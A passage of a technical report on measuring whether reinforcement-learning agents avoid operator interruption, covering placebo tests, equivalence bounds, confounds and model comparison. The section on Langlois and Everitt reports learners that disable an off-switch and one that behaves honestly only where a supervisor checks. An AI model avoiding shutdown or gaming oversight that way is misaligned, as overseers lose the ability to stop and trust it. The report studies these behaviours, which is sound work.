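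The controls need a mirrored boundary too, but one where nothing happens. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes the general idea of a placebo test, which looks for an effect in a place where there shouldn't be one. Here we cut the control runs once at +1 and, separately, once at −1. Let m₊ and m₋ be the mean positions of the agents with real stops at +1 and −1, and let k₊ and k₋ be the means of the controls with cuts at the same places. The average shift away from the stop is

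A = (m₋ − m₊)/2 − (k₋ − k₊)/2

A constant lean to one side cancels within each bracket, even if the interrupted agents lean more than the controls. The second term subtracts the effect of cutting. For Brownian carts, m₋ and k₋ are both +0.47 and m₊ and k₊ are both −0.47, so A is zero, as it should be.

We can also run a placebo check on the analysis by randomly labeling half of the uninterrupted training runs "interrupted", testing for a difference, and repeating this many times. A sound test at the 5% level should give a false positive in about 5% of the repetitions, but a test that treats time steps as independent would do so far more often.

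#### Permutation tests over training runs

Training runs often have skewed or two-peaked distributions, so it helps to have a test that doesn't assume a bell curve. A *permutation test* works as follows:

1. Reduce each training run to one number, such as the mean position over its cut episodes.
2. Calculate the difference between the average for the interrupted runs and the average for the controls.
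3. Shuffle the labels "interrupted" and "control" among the training runs and calculate the difference again. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one.

The shuffling has to happen at the right level. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) trained each simulated robot body with three random seeds. To compare families of bodies, it shuffled the family labels among bodies instead of among all 900 training runs.

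If the runs come in pairs, we flip the signs of the differences instead. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states that this test requires the two members of each pair to be interchangeable under the null model, or the differences to be independent and symmetric around zero. Möhn's five sets give 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs. For Sarsa, 22 of them give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 69%. For Q-learning, 16 do, so the p-value is 50%.

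Five pairs could not have produced a significant result in this test. Even if all five differences had the same sign, the two-sided p-value would be 2/32, or 6.25%. With seven pairs, as in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026), the smallest possible p-value is 2/128, or 1.6%.

The number of training runs should depend on how much their results vary and how small an effect matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that it takes about 16 training runs per group to detect an improvement of five percentage points, and about 99 to detect two points. The calculation uses the variation between independent training runs, and the guide warns against substituting the variation between moments of the same run, which measures something else. For Möhn's sets, detecting a doubling of the ratio of left to right with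 80% power would take about 35 sets for Sarsa and 16 for Q-learning.

#### Equivalence bounds

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the agent is indifferent to interruption. Möhn's five sets, for example, would have missed even a large effect. A claim of indifference needs evidence that any shift is negligible, which an *equivalence test* can provide. The experimenter chooses a margin δ, the largest shift too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out a shift of δ or more in either direction.

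The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, apply it with the training run as the unit. They prove that passing both tests at the 5% level is equivalent to having a 90% confidence interval entirely between −δ and +δ. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) also distinguishes this 90% interval from the 95% interval used in an ordinary test for a difference. Krishnamachari recommends the stricter 95% interval for equivalence tests as well.

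For Möhn's sets, the 90% interval runs from −2.44 to +1.58 for Sarsa and from −1.85 to +0.83 for Q-learning. If we had set the margin at a doubling (1 on this scale), neither learner would pass. The Sarsa interval extends from a 5.4-fold increase in the left-to-right ratio to a threefold decrease, so it includes most of the four- to sixfold effect originally claimed. The Q-learning interval includes all of the claimed two- to threefold effect. Möhn was right to withdraw the claims for lack of support, but these data don't refute them.

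Equivalence takes a lot of training runs to establish. If the two methods truly perform the same, Knopov and Shvai's approximate formula for the number of runs per group, with 80% power, is

n = 2τ² · (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

where τ is the standard deviation between training runs. In an earlier study, Knopov had trained each of two image models twice and could not show that they were equivalent, although their scores differed by less than the margin. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that two training runs per method had only about a 3% chance of success and that 12 would have been needed.

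Suppose the mean position of Möhn's cart varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 units, and we want to rule out a shift of 0.05. The formula gives about 274 training runs per group. Halving that margin to 0.025 would quadruple the number of runs. Experimenters have to choose the margin first, because those with too few runs may be tempted to widen it until the agent passes. They should base it on a practical question, such as how large a shift would noticeably change how often the operator has to step in.

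If nobody chose a margin in advance, the experimenter can report the smallest margin that the data would satisfy, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for language models' reports about their own processing. For Möhn's sets, this margin is a factor of 5.4 for Sarsa and 3.6 for Q-learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this an exclusion bound, because it rules out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are negligible.

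## Why learned policies depart from a random walk without avoiding interruption

An agent can differ from its baseline by far more than chance would explain without being averse to interruption. Sometimes its behavior only looks like avoidance, because it would behave the same way if no operator ever stopped it. In other cases, the stops do cause the agent to avoid the boundary, but for a mundane reason such as how the learning program records them.

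A matched control has the same momentum, task and learning rule as the interrupted agent, so comparing the two removes most of the effects that only look like avoidance. Any effect that depends on the stops will still appear as a difference between the agents, but the comparison can't identify which cause produced it.

### Persistence

A *persistent walk* is a random walk whose next step tends to repeat the last one. Suppose a walker repeats its last step with probability 0.9 and reverses with probability 0.1. The correlation between neighbouring steps is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the correlation between steps two apart is 0.8² = 0.64, and so on. To find how fast the variance of the walker's position grows, we add up these correlations and count each pair twice:

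1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 1 + 2 × 4 = 9

Over a long walk, the variance therefore grows nine times as fast as a coin-tosser's, so the typical distance from the start is three times as large. The table gives our approximate figures for steps of 0.02 units.

| Measurement | Coin-tosser | Persistent walker |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching +1 within 500 steps, open on the left | 2.5% | 42% |
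| Time on the left ÷ time on the right, cart's track, 500 steps | 1.01 | 1.6 |
| Average number of changes of side in 10,000 steps, no boundaries | 39 | 23 |
| Chance of ending at +1, cart's track, no time limit | 71% | 70% |

The persistent walker is indifferent to the boundary, but compared with a coin-tosser, it seems drawn to the boundary if we count how often it gets there and seems to avoid it if we compare the time spent on each side. Without a time limit, its chance of ending at +1 is nearly the same as the coin-tosser's, because that chance depends on the room on each side and not on speed.

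The error comes from estimating the walker's speed from single steps. An experimenter who instead measures the walker's displacement over 100 steps will find a variance 8.6 times the coin-tosser's, close to the long-run figure.

#### Untrained networks

Whether an untrained agent moves like a random walker depends on how it chooses its actions. Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, studied neural networks with random weights in a simple world where each action moves the agent directly. A network of a standard size, with two hidden layers of 256 units, moved the agent in nearly straight lines, a kind of motion physicists call *ballistic*.

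The paths are nearly straight because the network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. After one step the agent is in almost the same place, so it chooses almost the same action again. Adamczyk proves a limit on how far the path can bend. Suppose the agent's first step is 0.01 units long, no later step is longer, and moving the agent by one unit would change its chosen step by at most 0.01 units. After 20 steps it has travelled about 0.2 units and is at most 0.02 units from the straight line along its first step. The limit grows with the square of the number of steps, so the path can eventually turn.

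Drawing a new random network at every step produced diffusive motion instead. But experimenters normally keep one network for a whole episode, and Adamczyk points out that returning it to the same start gives little variety. If an untrained network heads left in a hundred episodes, they may therefore provide only one independent sample, the random draw of its weights.

The result comes from a toy model with deterministic policies, and a network that outputs action probabilities would move less regularly. Möhn's learners started with every weight at zero and broke ties at random, so their first actions were random.

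#### Animals that follow walls

Biologists faced a similar problem with animals that stay near walls. A cockroach that runs straight ahead in a round arena soon meets the wall, and because the wall keeps curving into its path, the cockroach will follow it whether or not it is attracted to walls.

Creed and Miller (1990), in *Interpreting animal wall-following behavior*, distinguished passive from active wall-following by using walls that curve away from the animal. A passive follower will keep going straight and leave such a wall, while an active follower will turn to stay with it. More than half of the running American cockroaches left curves less than a metre in diameter, although biologists had considered the species strongly attracted to contact with walls.

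Fruit flies in a round arena with a radius of 4.2 cm spent over 90% of their time within 6 mm of the edge, a ring that makes up only 27% of the floor. *Modeling Drosophila Positional Preferences in Open Field Arenas* (Soibam, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2012) notes that flies follow even the outward-curving walls of an hourglass-shaped arena, so persistence alone can't explain their behaviour.

The researchers measured the flies' steps and turns in the middle of the round arena, where they assumed the wall had no effect. They added a short-range attraction to walls, adjusted its strength to fit the same arena, and used the model to predict where flies would go in other arenas. The predictions matched the flies' behavior in four arenas, including a square and the hourglass. In spirals and an arena shaped like Texas, the flies preferred the edges more than the model predicted.

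We could test an interrupted agent in the same way, by measuring its persistence far from the boundary and using that to predict its movement near it. This works only if the agent doesn't respond to the boundary from that far away.

### Stabilising control

A random walker's spread grows without limit. A cart that balances a pole is *mean-reverting*: its policy pushes it back after it strays, so its spread levels off. For a smooth mean-reverting process with normally distributed positions, the average number of outward crossings of a boundary per unit of time is

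(v / 2πs) · exp(−b² / 2s²)

where *b* is the distance from the centre to the boundary, *s* is the standard deviation of the position and *v* is the standard deviation of the velocity. With *b* and *v* both equal to 1, reducing *s* from 0.45 to 0.35 changes the average gap between crossings from 33 time units to 130. A small gain in control therefore cuts crossings roughly fourfold. If the cart also slows down in proportion, the reduction is fivefold.

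The formula applies to any line at distance *b*, whether or not an operator waits there. A learner that becomes steadier during training will cross both +1 and −1 less and less often, by the same factor. On a plot of the +1 crossings alone, this looks exactly like growing avoidance, so the mirrored boundary from the previous section is useful for telling the two apart.

Mean reversion also makes a baseline unreliable if it takes its diffusion rate from the start of a run. Suppose some carts follow Brownian motion, while others spread equally fast at first but level off at a standard deviation of 0.35. On an open track, half of the Brownian carts reach +1 within 2.2 time units. Half of the mean-reverting carts reach it within about 10, even though they have no aversion to the boundary.

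In Möhn's corrected data, the spread for Sarsa was 0.374 with interruptions and 0.450 without. By the formula, the narrower spread would cut crossings by a factor of 2.5 if the speeds were equal. But the interruptions may have caused the narrowing, so we can't assume it reflects only skill.

### The shape of the space and the location of the reward

Walls affect both where an agent spends its time and where it goes next. *Animal Intermittent Locomotion* (Christensen, Cocconi and Sendova-Franks, 2020) presents a theoretical null model for animals that move, pause and move again in an enclosed space, with a definition of a pause taken from research on ants in their nest. The model addresses how often an animal with no sense of direction would move forward after a pause, meaning within 90 degrees of the direction of its previous move.

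In open space the answer is one half. On a short line where the animal can reach any point in one move, it is one third:

1. Three successive stopping places are three random points on the line, and all six possible orders are equally likely.
2. The animal has kept going in the same direction only if the second point lies between the other two.
3. This is true in two of the six orders.

In a circle or a square, the chance falls to about 24%. It returns to one half as the moves become short compared with the space.

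The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an animal in a rectangular arena moves forward after 35% of 400 pauses, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 40%. Against a baseline of 50%, it seems to turn back unusually often. But if the arena's short side is three-quarters of its long side and the animal's longest move is 0.81 times the arena's diagonal, Christensen and colleagues give an expected value of 24.8%, so the animal is more persistent than expected by chance.

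In the same model, an animal that picks a point outside the arena picks again until it finds one inside. This rule alone makes it stop less often near the walls. In a square where the longest move is half the diagonal, we calculate that the animal stops in a corner only 39% as often as in an equal area at the centre. An observer who expected it to use the floor evenly would think it was avoiding the corners.

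#### Rewards that lie elsewhere

An agent may also stay away from a region because it has no reason to go there. Suppose the only reward in the five-cell corridor is at cell 0. A competent agent will walk left from cell 2 every time, whether or not there is an operator in cell 3. A random mover has a one in 1,024 chance of leaving at cell 0 in ten successive uninterrupted runs, so ten such runs by the agent would be strong evidence against a random walk, but only because the agent is competent at reaching the reward.

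Ecologists deal with this problem when they ask whether animals avoid roads. In *Roads as barriers to animal movement in fragmented landscapes*, Shepard, Kuhns and colleagues (2008) radio-tracked eastern massasauga rattlesnakes and two species of box turtle. They compared each animal's number of road crossings with the number predicted by randomised versions of its path. All three species crossed significantly less often than predicted.

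Randomising an animal's path preserves how it moves but not necessarily where it needs to go. *Road avoidance and its energetic consequences for reptiles*, by Paterson, Baxter‐Gilbert and colleagues (2019), therefore added habitat to the null model. They simulated 50 persistent walks for each animal, using that animal's step lengths and turning angles. Each simulated turtle also had to spend roughly the same share of its time in wetlands as the real one. Where fences lined a road, simulated animals could cross only at culverts and other crossing structures.

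| | Observed | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Massasaugas: crossings per 100 days | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Massasaugas: average distance from the nearest road | 327 m | 289 m |
| Blanding's turtles: crossings per 100 days | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Blanding's turtles: average distance from the nearest road | 514 m | 612 m |

In data on 49 snakes and 286 turtles, both species crossed roads significantly less often than their simulated counterparts. The snakes' distance from roads did not differ significantly from the simulations, and the turtles stayed closer to roads than expected, so distance alone would have suggested that the turtles were attracted to roads. Paterson and colleagues suggest that gaps in the trees along roads give turtles places to bask and nest.

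Turtles in Ontario crossed slow paved roads half as often as even this careful null model predicted, but crossed fast ones slightly more often than predicted. This is puzzling, and the researchers suspect that road type is correlated with some habitat feature they didn't measure. They also kept only animals with at least eight recorded locations. If vehicles killed some animals before they reached eight, the sample would be missing some of the most frequent crossers and would make the species look more cautious than it is.

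### Caution about the agent's own mistakes

Persistence, steady control and a reward elsewhere would make a learned policy depart from a random walk even if there were no operator to interrupt it. Learning rules, however, can make the policy actually depend on the interruptions.

On the cliff grid described at the start, Sarsa learns to stay away from the edge and Q-learning does not. To see why, suppose the route along the edge takes ten steps and a route one row back takes twelve. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which ends the episode. It makes a random move one time in ten, and one of the four directions leads over the edge, so the chance of a fall is 2.5% per step along the edge.

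Q-learning values the edge route at −10 and the other route at −12, so it chooses the edge. Sarsa also counts the agent's random moves, which give the agent a 22% chance of falling along the edge. It values the edge route at about −31 and the other at about −13, so it stays away from the edge. Q-learning's estimate is correct for an agent that has stopped exploring, and Sarsa's is correct for the agent as it behaves during training.

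An interruption boundary acts like a cliff if crossing it reduces future reward. Sarsa will then learn to keep a margin between the agent and the boundary to protect against the agent's own random moves, and the size of the margin will depend on how often the agent makes them. With these numbers, Sarsa would switch to the route along the edge if the agent moved at random less than about 0.8% of the time. An experimenter can therefore train groups of agents at different exploration rates. If the margin shrinks as the rate falls, much of the apparent avoidance is caution about exploration. Turning exploration off only after training won't show this, because the agent has already learned its route.

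### Which action the learner records

When an operator overrides an agent, the agent chooses one action but carries out another. The learning program has to record one of the two, and which one it records can be enough to make the agent avoid interruption.

Suppose the agent can walk through a tile to a reward of 10 or take a detour to a reward of 8. On half of its visits to the tile, the operator overrides "forward" with "turn aside", which leads to a reward of 0.

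- If the program records the action carried out, "forward" has led to 10 every time and "turn aside" to 0. Q-learning values the tile at 10 and walks through it.
- If the program records the action the agent chose, "forward" has led to 10 half the time and to 0 half the time. Q-learning values the tile at 5 and takes the detour.

Because the operator and the learning rule are the same in both cases, Leike and colleagues had to change which move Rainbow learned from before it would ignore interruptions.

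Langlois and Everitt (2021) give a general account of such overrides in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They distinguish *Empirical Sarsa*, the ordinary version, whose updates include any override, from *Virtual Sarsa*, which updates on the action the agent chose, as Orseau and Armstrong proposed. They prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both learn the policy that would be best if nobody overrode the agent, as long as they try every action in every situation infinitely often. Empirical Sarsa takes future overrides into account but ignores any override of its current action.

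They also tested an *evolution strategy*, which tries many policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. It makes no assumptions about how rewards arise, so it accounts for every effect of the overrides.

In the main test, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. It can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent scores −3.

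| Learner | Where it works | In the simulation | In reality | Usual score | Disables the off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −3 | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −3 | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | would exploit | 1 | yes |
| Evolution strategy | reality | honest | exploits | 3 | yes |

For each learner, all 100 training runs ended with the same policy. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa reached the supervisor's check every time. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by staying in the simulation. The evolution strategy learned to behave well where the supervisor checked and exploit the flaw elsewhere. A count of interruptions alone would have been zero for the evolution strategy, although it had chosen the supervised task.

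The last column comes from the off-switch gridworld, with 15 training runs per learner. Virtual Sarsa is an on-policy method, but like Q-learning, it leaves the switch alone. The usual division into on-policy and off-policy methods therefore doesn't predict which learners will avoid interruption. A more useful distinction is whether overrides enter the learner's estimates.

Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. In another gridworld, a bottle of whisky gives the agent a small reward but makes most of its later moves random. The two learners that left the off-switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that disabled the switch avoided it. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if the program recorded the moves the agent chose instead of the random moves that replaced them.

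### Endings and cut-offs

If a stop ends the episode, the program must also decide what the future after the stop is worth. It can record the stop as a true *ending*, after which the agent earns nothing. Or it can record a *cut-off*, after which the agent would have gone on earning if the experimenter had let it. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two rules for updating an estimate:

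- after an ending: target = r
- after a cut-off: target = r + γ · V(s′)

Here *r* is the reward for the last step, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the learner's estimate of future reward from the state it has just reached.

The difference is large for the cart. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, balancing the pole forever has a value of 100. Suppose the step that takes the cart past +1 earns 0. If the program records an ending, the target for that step is 0, so training strongly favors staying away from the boundary. If it records a cut-off and V(s′) is accurate, the target is 99. Crossing then lowers the return by only about 1, the reward missed on that step.

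Pardo and colleagues wrote mainly about time limits, but they say the cut-off rule is valid for any early stop that the environment doesn't cause. They showed its effect on a small grid with a reward of 50 in the top-right corner and 20 in the bottom-left corner. Each move subtracted 1 point, and each episode lasted at most three steps. A Q-learner that recorded time-outs as endings headed for whichever reward was closer. When it recorded them as cut-offs instead, it headed for the 50 from everywhere on the grid. An observer who saw the first learner head for the 20 could have wrongly concluded that it was avoiding the right side of the grid.

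The rule also matters in harder tasks. A simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps when the program recorded time-outs as cut-offs.

#### When a cut-off acts like an ending

Recording a cut-off doesn't help if V(s′) is wrong. Suppose the operator stops the agent on every crossing, and the learner keeps its estimates in a table that starts at zero. The learner never continues from a state beyond the boundary, so its estimates there stay at zero. The target for a crossing is then 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, the same as if the program had recorded an ending.

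A learner like Möhn's, which estimates values with smooth functions over the whole track, will instead extrapolate from the left of the boundary, and the results are hard to predict. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting positions so that the learner explores more widely. With an interruption boundary, this would mean starting or continuing some runs beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong's proof similarly requires that some interruptions fail.

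#### Time limits without an operator

Time limits can distort behaviour even in a control. An agent that can't tell how much time is left experiences time-outs as random endings in the places where it tends to be when time runs out. In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent that stays in its starting position for a whole episode of T steps will perceive a 1/T chance of the episode ending there, but if it always moves away, it will perceive no chance of an ending there.

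A skilled cart will often reach its limit of 500 steps. If it is usually on the right when it times out, and the program records time-outs as ordinary endings, the estimated value of positions on the right will drop and the cart may start to favour the left. A control with the same limit would have the same problem, so the experimenter should check how the program records time-outs before interpreting a lean in either group.

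### What an interrupted learner never experiences

Interruptions also determine which situations the learner can learn from. A control that crosses +1 goes on to practise between +1 and +2.4, so it learns how to recover from there and that the track ends at +2.4, while the interrupted learner learns neither.

This also affects behaviour on the left. Möhn's learners represented the whole track with the same 256 functions, so a correction at +1.5 also changed the estimates at −0.5. The control's later policy may therefore differ from the interrupted learner's everywhere, even if the program treats the stops as harmless cut-offs.

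Missing experience can make a learner consistently favor one route even when interruption carries no penalty. Suppose two routes, left and right, both give a reward of 1. The operator stops half of the runs on the right, and the learner learns nothing from a stopped run. It picks a route at random until it receives a reward, then repeats that route. It is therefore more likely to settle on the left.

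1. In each attempt, the learner earns its first reward on the left with probability 1/2.
2. It earns its first reward on the right with probability 1/4, because the operator stops half of those runs.
3. The first reward therefore comes from the left in two cases out of three.

Two-thirds of such learners settle on the left, compared with half of the controls. With enough training runs, this difference would be highly significant, even though no learner lost any reward by being interrupted. The interruptions caused the preference for the left, but only because these learners never found out what reward the right route gives. A few uninterrupted runs on the right would show this, since a learner that has tried both routes would have no reason to prefer the left.

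### Avoidance that the baseline hides

The same mechanisms can also make an agent that avoids the boundary look indifferent or even attracted to it. For example, in *RatInABox, a toolkit for modelling locomotion and neuronal activity in continuous environments*, walls gently repel the simulated rodent. But the rodent can't turn quickly, so it spends extra time along walls and in corners, as real rodents do.

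The simulated agents in *Smart self-propelled particles* show a similar conflict between measurements. They were optimised to visit as many different parts of an enclosed arena as possible. They avoid walls by turning away when close, but still spend most of their time near the edges, so occupancy alone suggests that the walls attract them.

Persistence can also hide avoidance in crossing counts. The persistent walker in the table above has a 42% chance of reaching +1 within 500 steps. If a similar agent avoided the boundary enough to halve that chance, it would still reach +1 in 21% of episodes, about eight times as often as a coin-tosser with the same step length. Testing this agent against the coin-tosser would give strong evidence of attraction.

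Estimating the baseline from the agent under test can cause the same error. Paterson and colleagues simulated animals using the step lengths and turning angles of the tracked animals. If animals near roads take shorter steps or turn back more often, the simulated animals do so too, and the comparison understates the avoidance. Likewise, a cart that learned to hold still because of the stops would have a low diffusion rate, and a random walker with that rate would rarely cross either. We should therefore measure persistence and diffusion in the matched control.

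Finally, the task reward may lead the agent to cross a boundary that it would otherwise avoid. Suppose a safe exit gives a reward of 10 and an exit beyond the boundary gives 30, but the operator stops half of the attempts to reach the second exit. Suppose the agent also treats each stop as a loss of 5, on top of the missed reward. Trying for the second exit is then worth ½ × 30 − ½ × 5 = 12.5 on average, which is more than 10, so the agent heads for the boundary every time and the operator stops it in half of its episodes.

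The agent's aversion to interruption would show only at other rewards. An agent that is averse only to missing the reward stops trying for the second exit when that exit's reward is below 20, whereas this agent stops when it is below 25. If the reward were 22, the former would always try for the second exit and this agent never would.

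## Comparing reflex, task goal and avoidance as explanations

In the five-cell corridor where the operator always stops the agent in cell 3, ten uninterrupted runs in a row are enough to reject the random mover. But an agent that wants a reward at cell 0 and an agent that wants to avoid the operator would both exit at cell 0 every time, so the ten runs fit both explanations equally well.

We calculate a p-value from the null model alone, so it can't show this tie. To see the tie, we have to write each explanation as a model and compare their *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the observed behaviour under each model. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing the data are the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. In the corridor, that ratio is 1 for the reward-seeker and the avoider, so the ten runs should not change our opinion about which of them we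 are watching.

### Devices and goal-seekers

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies this method to paths through a gridworld. It compares a *device*, which reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule, with a *goal-seeker*, which chooses its moves to reach a goal. (The paper calls the goal-seeker an "agent", but this report uses that word more broadly.) The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can explain the same system either mechanically or by its beliefs and desires, and that one explanation is often more useful.

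The device knows only its last move and what lies directly ahead of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or a balloon in one of four colours. That makes 24 possible contexts. A rule assigns one of four moves to each context, so there are about 280 trillion rules without any randomness. The researchers don't pick one rule. They average over all of them, including rules that work only some of the time. If the system visits a context *T* times and makes the four moves T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄ times, the probability for that context is

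3! · T₁! · T₂! · T₃! · T₄! / (T + 3)!

The device's likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all contexts. If a system makes the same move on all eight visits to a context, that context contributes a factor of 1/165, whereas a random mover would make those eight moves with probability 1/65,536.

The goal-seeker wants one of four balloons, which stay in fixed places. For each balloon, the researchers work out the best moves from every cell. They assume that the goal-seeker makes a best move with some unknown probability, and average over all values from 0 to 1. If there is always exactly one best move, and the system makes it *k* times out of *T*, the likelihood for that balloon is

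(1/3)^(T − k) / [ (T + 1) · (T choose k) ]

They then average over the four balloons. Eight perfect moves towards one balloon get 1/9 from that goal, and so at least 1/36 overall.

Finally, they give the device and the goal-seeker equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of each likelihood. A lower value means a better fit, and a difference of 2.3 means that one explanation makes the path ten times as probable as the other does.

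| Path | Device | Goal-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The direct path to a balloon is about 940 times as probable for a goal-seeker as for a device that simply reacts to nearby cells. Even the roundabout path is more probable for a goal-seeker, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there.

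The results in the last two rows depend heavily on which explanations are compared. The path that changes direction looks like a device's only because the goal-seeker has to keep one goal throughout. When the researchers let the goal-seeker change goals, its score improved from 92.14 to 30.30, and the path was classified as a goal-seeker's instead. On the random path, the device has a posterior probability of 92%. But a model that gives each move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, better than either the device or the goal-seeker. If we add this random mover as a third candidate with equal prior weight, its probability is about 95% and the device's falls to about 5%. A null model should therefore stay in the comparison when other explanations are added.

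### Adding avoidance as a goal

Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say of the wall-turning system that "it wants to avoid walls". Their scores don't test this explanation, because the only goals allowed were the four balloons. The scores make the device about 100 billion times as probable as the goal-seeker. (The posterior probability printed beside them implies a factor of about 30 million, which would be just as decisive.) The score of 45.55 is therefore evidence only that the system wasn't heading for a balloon.

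Wall avoidance would probably have lost to the rule "turn right at a wall" anyway. In the middle of a room, almost any move suits a system that only wants to stay off the walls, so this goal gives many moves similar probability, while the rule predicts each one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, found a similar effect when they scored how much better a goal predicts behaviour than a uniformly random policy does. They enlarged the goal region of a small gridworld from one square to four and tested an optimal policy for each version. The score for the true goal fell as the goal got easier. Staying out of one region is usually a very easy goal, so avoidance on its own will tend to score low even for agents that do avoid.

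It is better to add avoidance to a task. We can give the goal-seeker the utility

task reward − κ · (number of interruptions)

where κ measures how much the agent minds being stopped, over and above the reward it loses. For each value of κ, we work out the best moves and calculate the likelihood as before. We also need a candidate that ignores interruptions, like the safely interruptible agent.

In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe exit worth 10 and an exit worth R beyond the boundary, where the operator stops half of all attempts.

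| Reward beyond the boundary | Ignores interruptions | κ = 0 | κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | beyond | safe | safe |
| 22 | beyond | beyond | safe |
| 30 | beyond | beyond | beyond |

Suppose that under each candidate, the agent picks the wrong exit one time in ten. If the agent takes the safe exit five times in a row when R is 22, the likelihood ratio in favour of κ = 5 over κ = 0 is 9⁵, or about 59,000. If R is 15, the same five choices are equally probable under both values, and collecting more choices at that R would not help to distinguish them.

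Prior assumptions matter most where the candidate explanations make the same predictions. If we initially thought κ = 0 was ten times as likely as κ = 5, we should still think so after any number of choices at R = 15. Prior assumptions matter less where the predictions differ. At R = 22, any κ above 2 predicts the safe exit, so even if we put only 1% of the avoider's prior weight on such values, we would find the avoider favoured by about 590 to 1.

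Orseau and colleagues suggest setting priors by simplicity, so that each extra bit needed to describe a device or a goal halves its weight. Adding an aversion to interruption would then be justified only if it predicted behaviour sufficiently better than the task alone. But the number of bits depends on the programming language. They also point out that the prior does not penalise a goal-seeker for planning, so if it penalised devices for computation time, everything might look like a goal-seeker. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal.

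Simplicity can't always tell us which explanation is right, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a goal and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the goal into actions. An agent that aims to avoid interruption and always picks its best move behaves exactly like one that aims to be interrupted and always picks its worst move. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the two descriptions are about equally simple, so we need to assume from the start that the agent is reasonably competent. This assumption seems safe for a cart that balances its pole for 500 steps, but less so for an agent that often fails at its task.

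MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent's choices affect its reward only through whether it gets interrupted, their measure of goal-directedness will be at least as high for staying uninterrupted as for the reward. This holds even if the agent wants only the reward and avoids interruption as a means to it. We can tell the two goals apart only by changing the situation so that staying uninterrupted no longer earns the reward.

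### Experiments that separate the explanations

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticise the method of *Agents and Devices* for considering only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not move if the pipe were wider. For Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This suggests changing those effects and checking whether the policy changes.

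Suppose two routes lead to an exit. The right-hand route is shorter, but it crosses a red tile where an operator stops the agent. The left-hand route has a coin on it. The agent always goes left, and we have three explanations:

- A *reflex* turns the agent away from anything red. Otherwise it takes the shorter route.
- A *task-seeker* wants the coin and takes no account of the operator.
- An *avoider* has no use for the coin. It would take the shorter route if nobody stopped it there.

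| Change | Reflex | Task-seeker | Avoider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | left | left | left |
| Move the red tile and the operator to the left-hand route | right | left | right |
| Send the operator away but leave the tile red | left | left | right |
| Keep the operator but paint over the tile | right | left | left |
| Charge a toll on the left-hand route | left at any toll | left until the toll exceeds the value of the coin | left until the toll exceeds the cost of being stopped |

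Moving the boundary, disarming it and hiding it each separate one explanation from the other two, so any two of these tests are enough to tell all three apart. The placebo boundary used for the cart can't distinguish the explanations because it involves no stops.

#### Whether the agent can know about the change

The predictions for an avoider assume that it knows what has changed. A frozen policy, which no longer learns, can't discover that the operator is gone, so it will keep going left and look like a reflex. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes made before the policy is chosen from changes made afterwards. In their view, the training process that produced a frozen policy is an agent, but the policy itself usually isn't. Training new learners with the boundary disarmed tests whether the stops caused the detour, while disarming it for a frozen policy shows which visible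 features the policy responds to.

In 2017, Leike and colleagues ran a frozen-policy test on a map where a bridge crosses a lake of lava. After training, they shifted the bridge up or down by one cell. On the original map, a policy that stays on the bridge is indistinguishable from one that avoids lava. On the shifted map, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out, because they had learned a route instead of learning to avoid lava.

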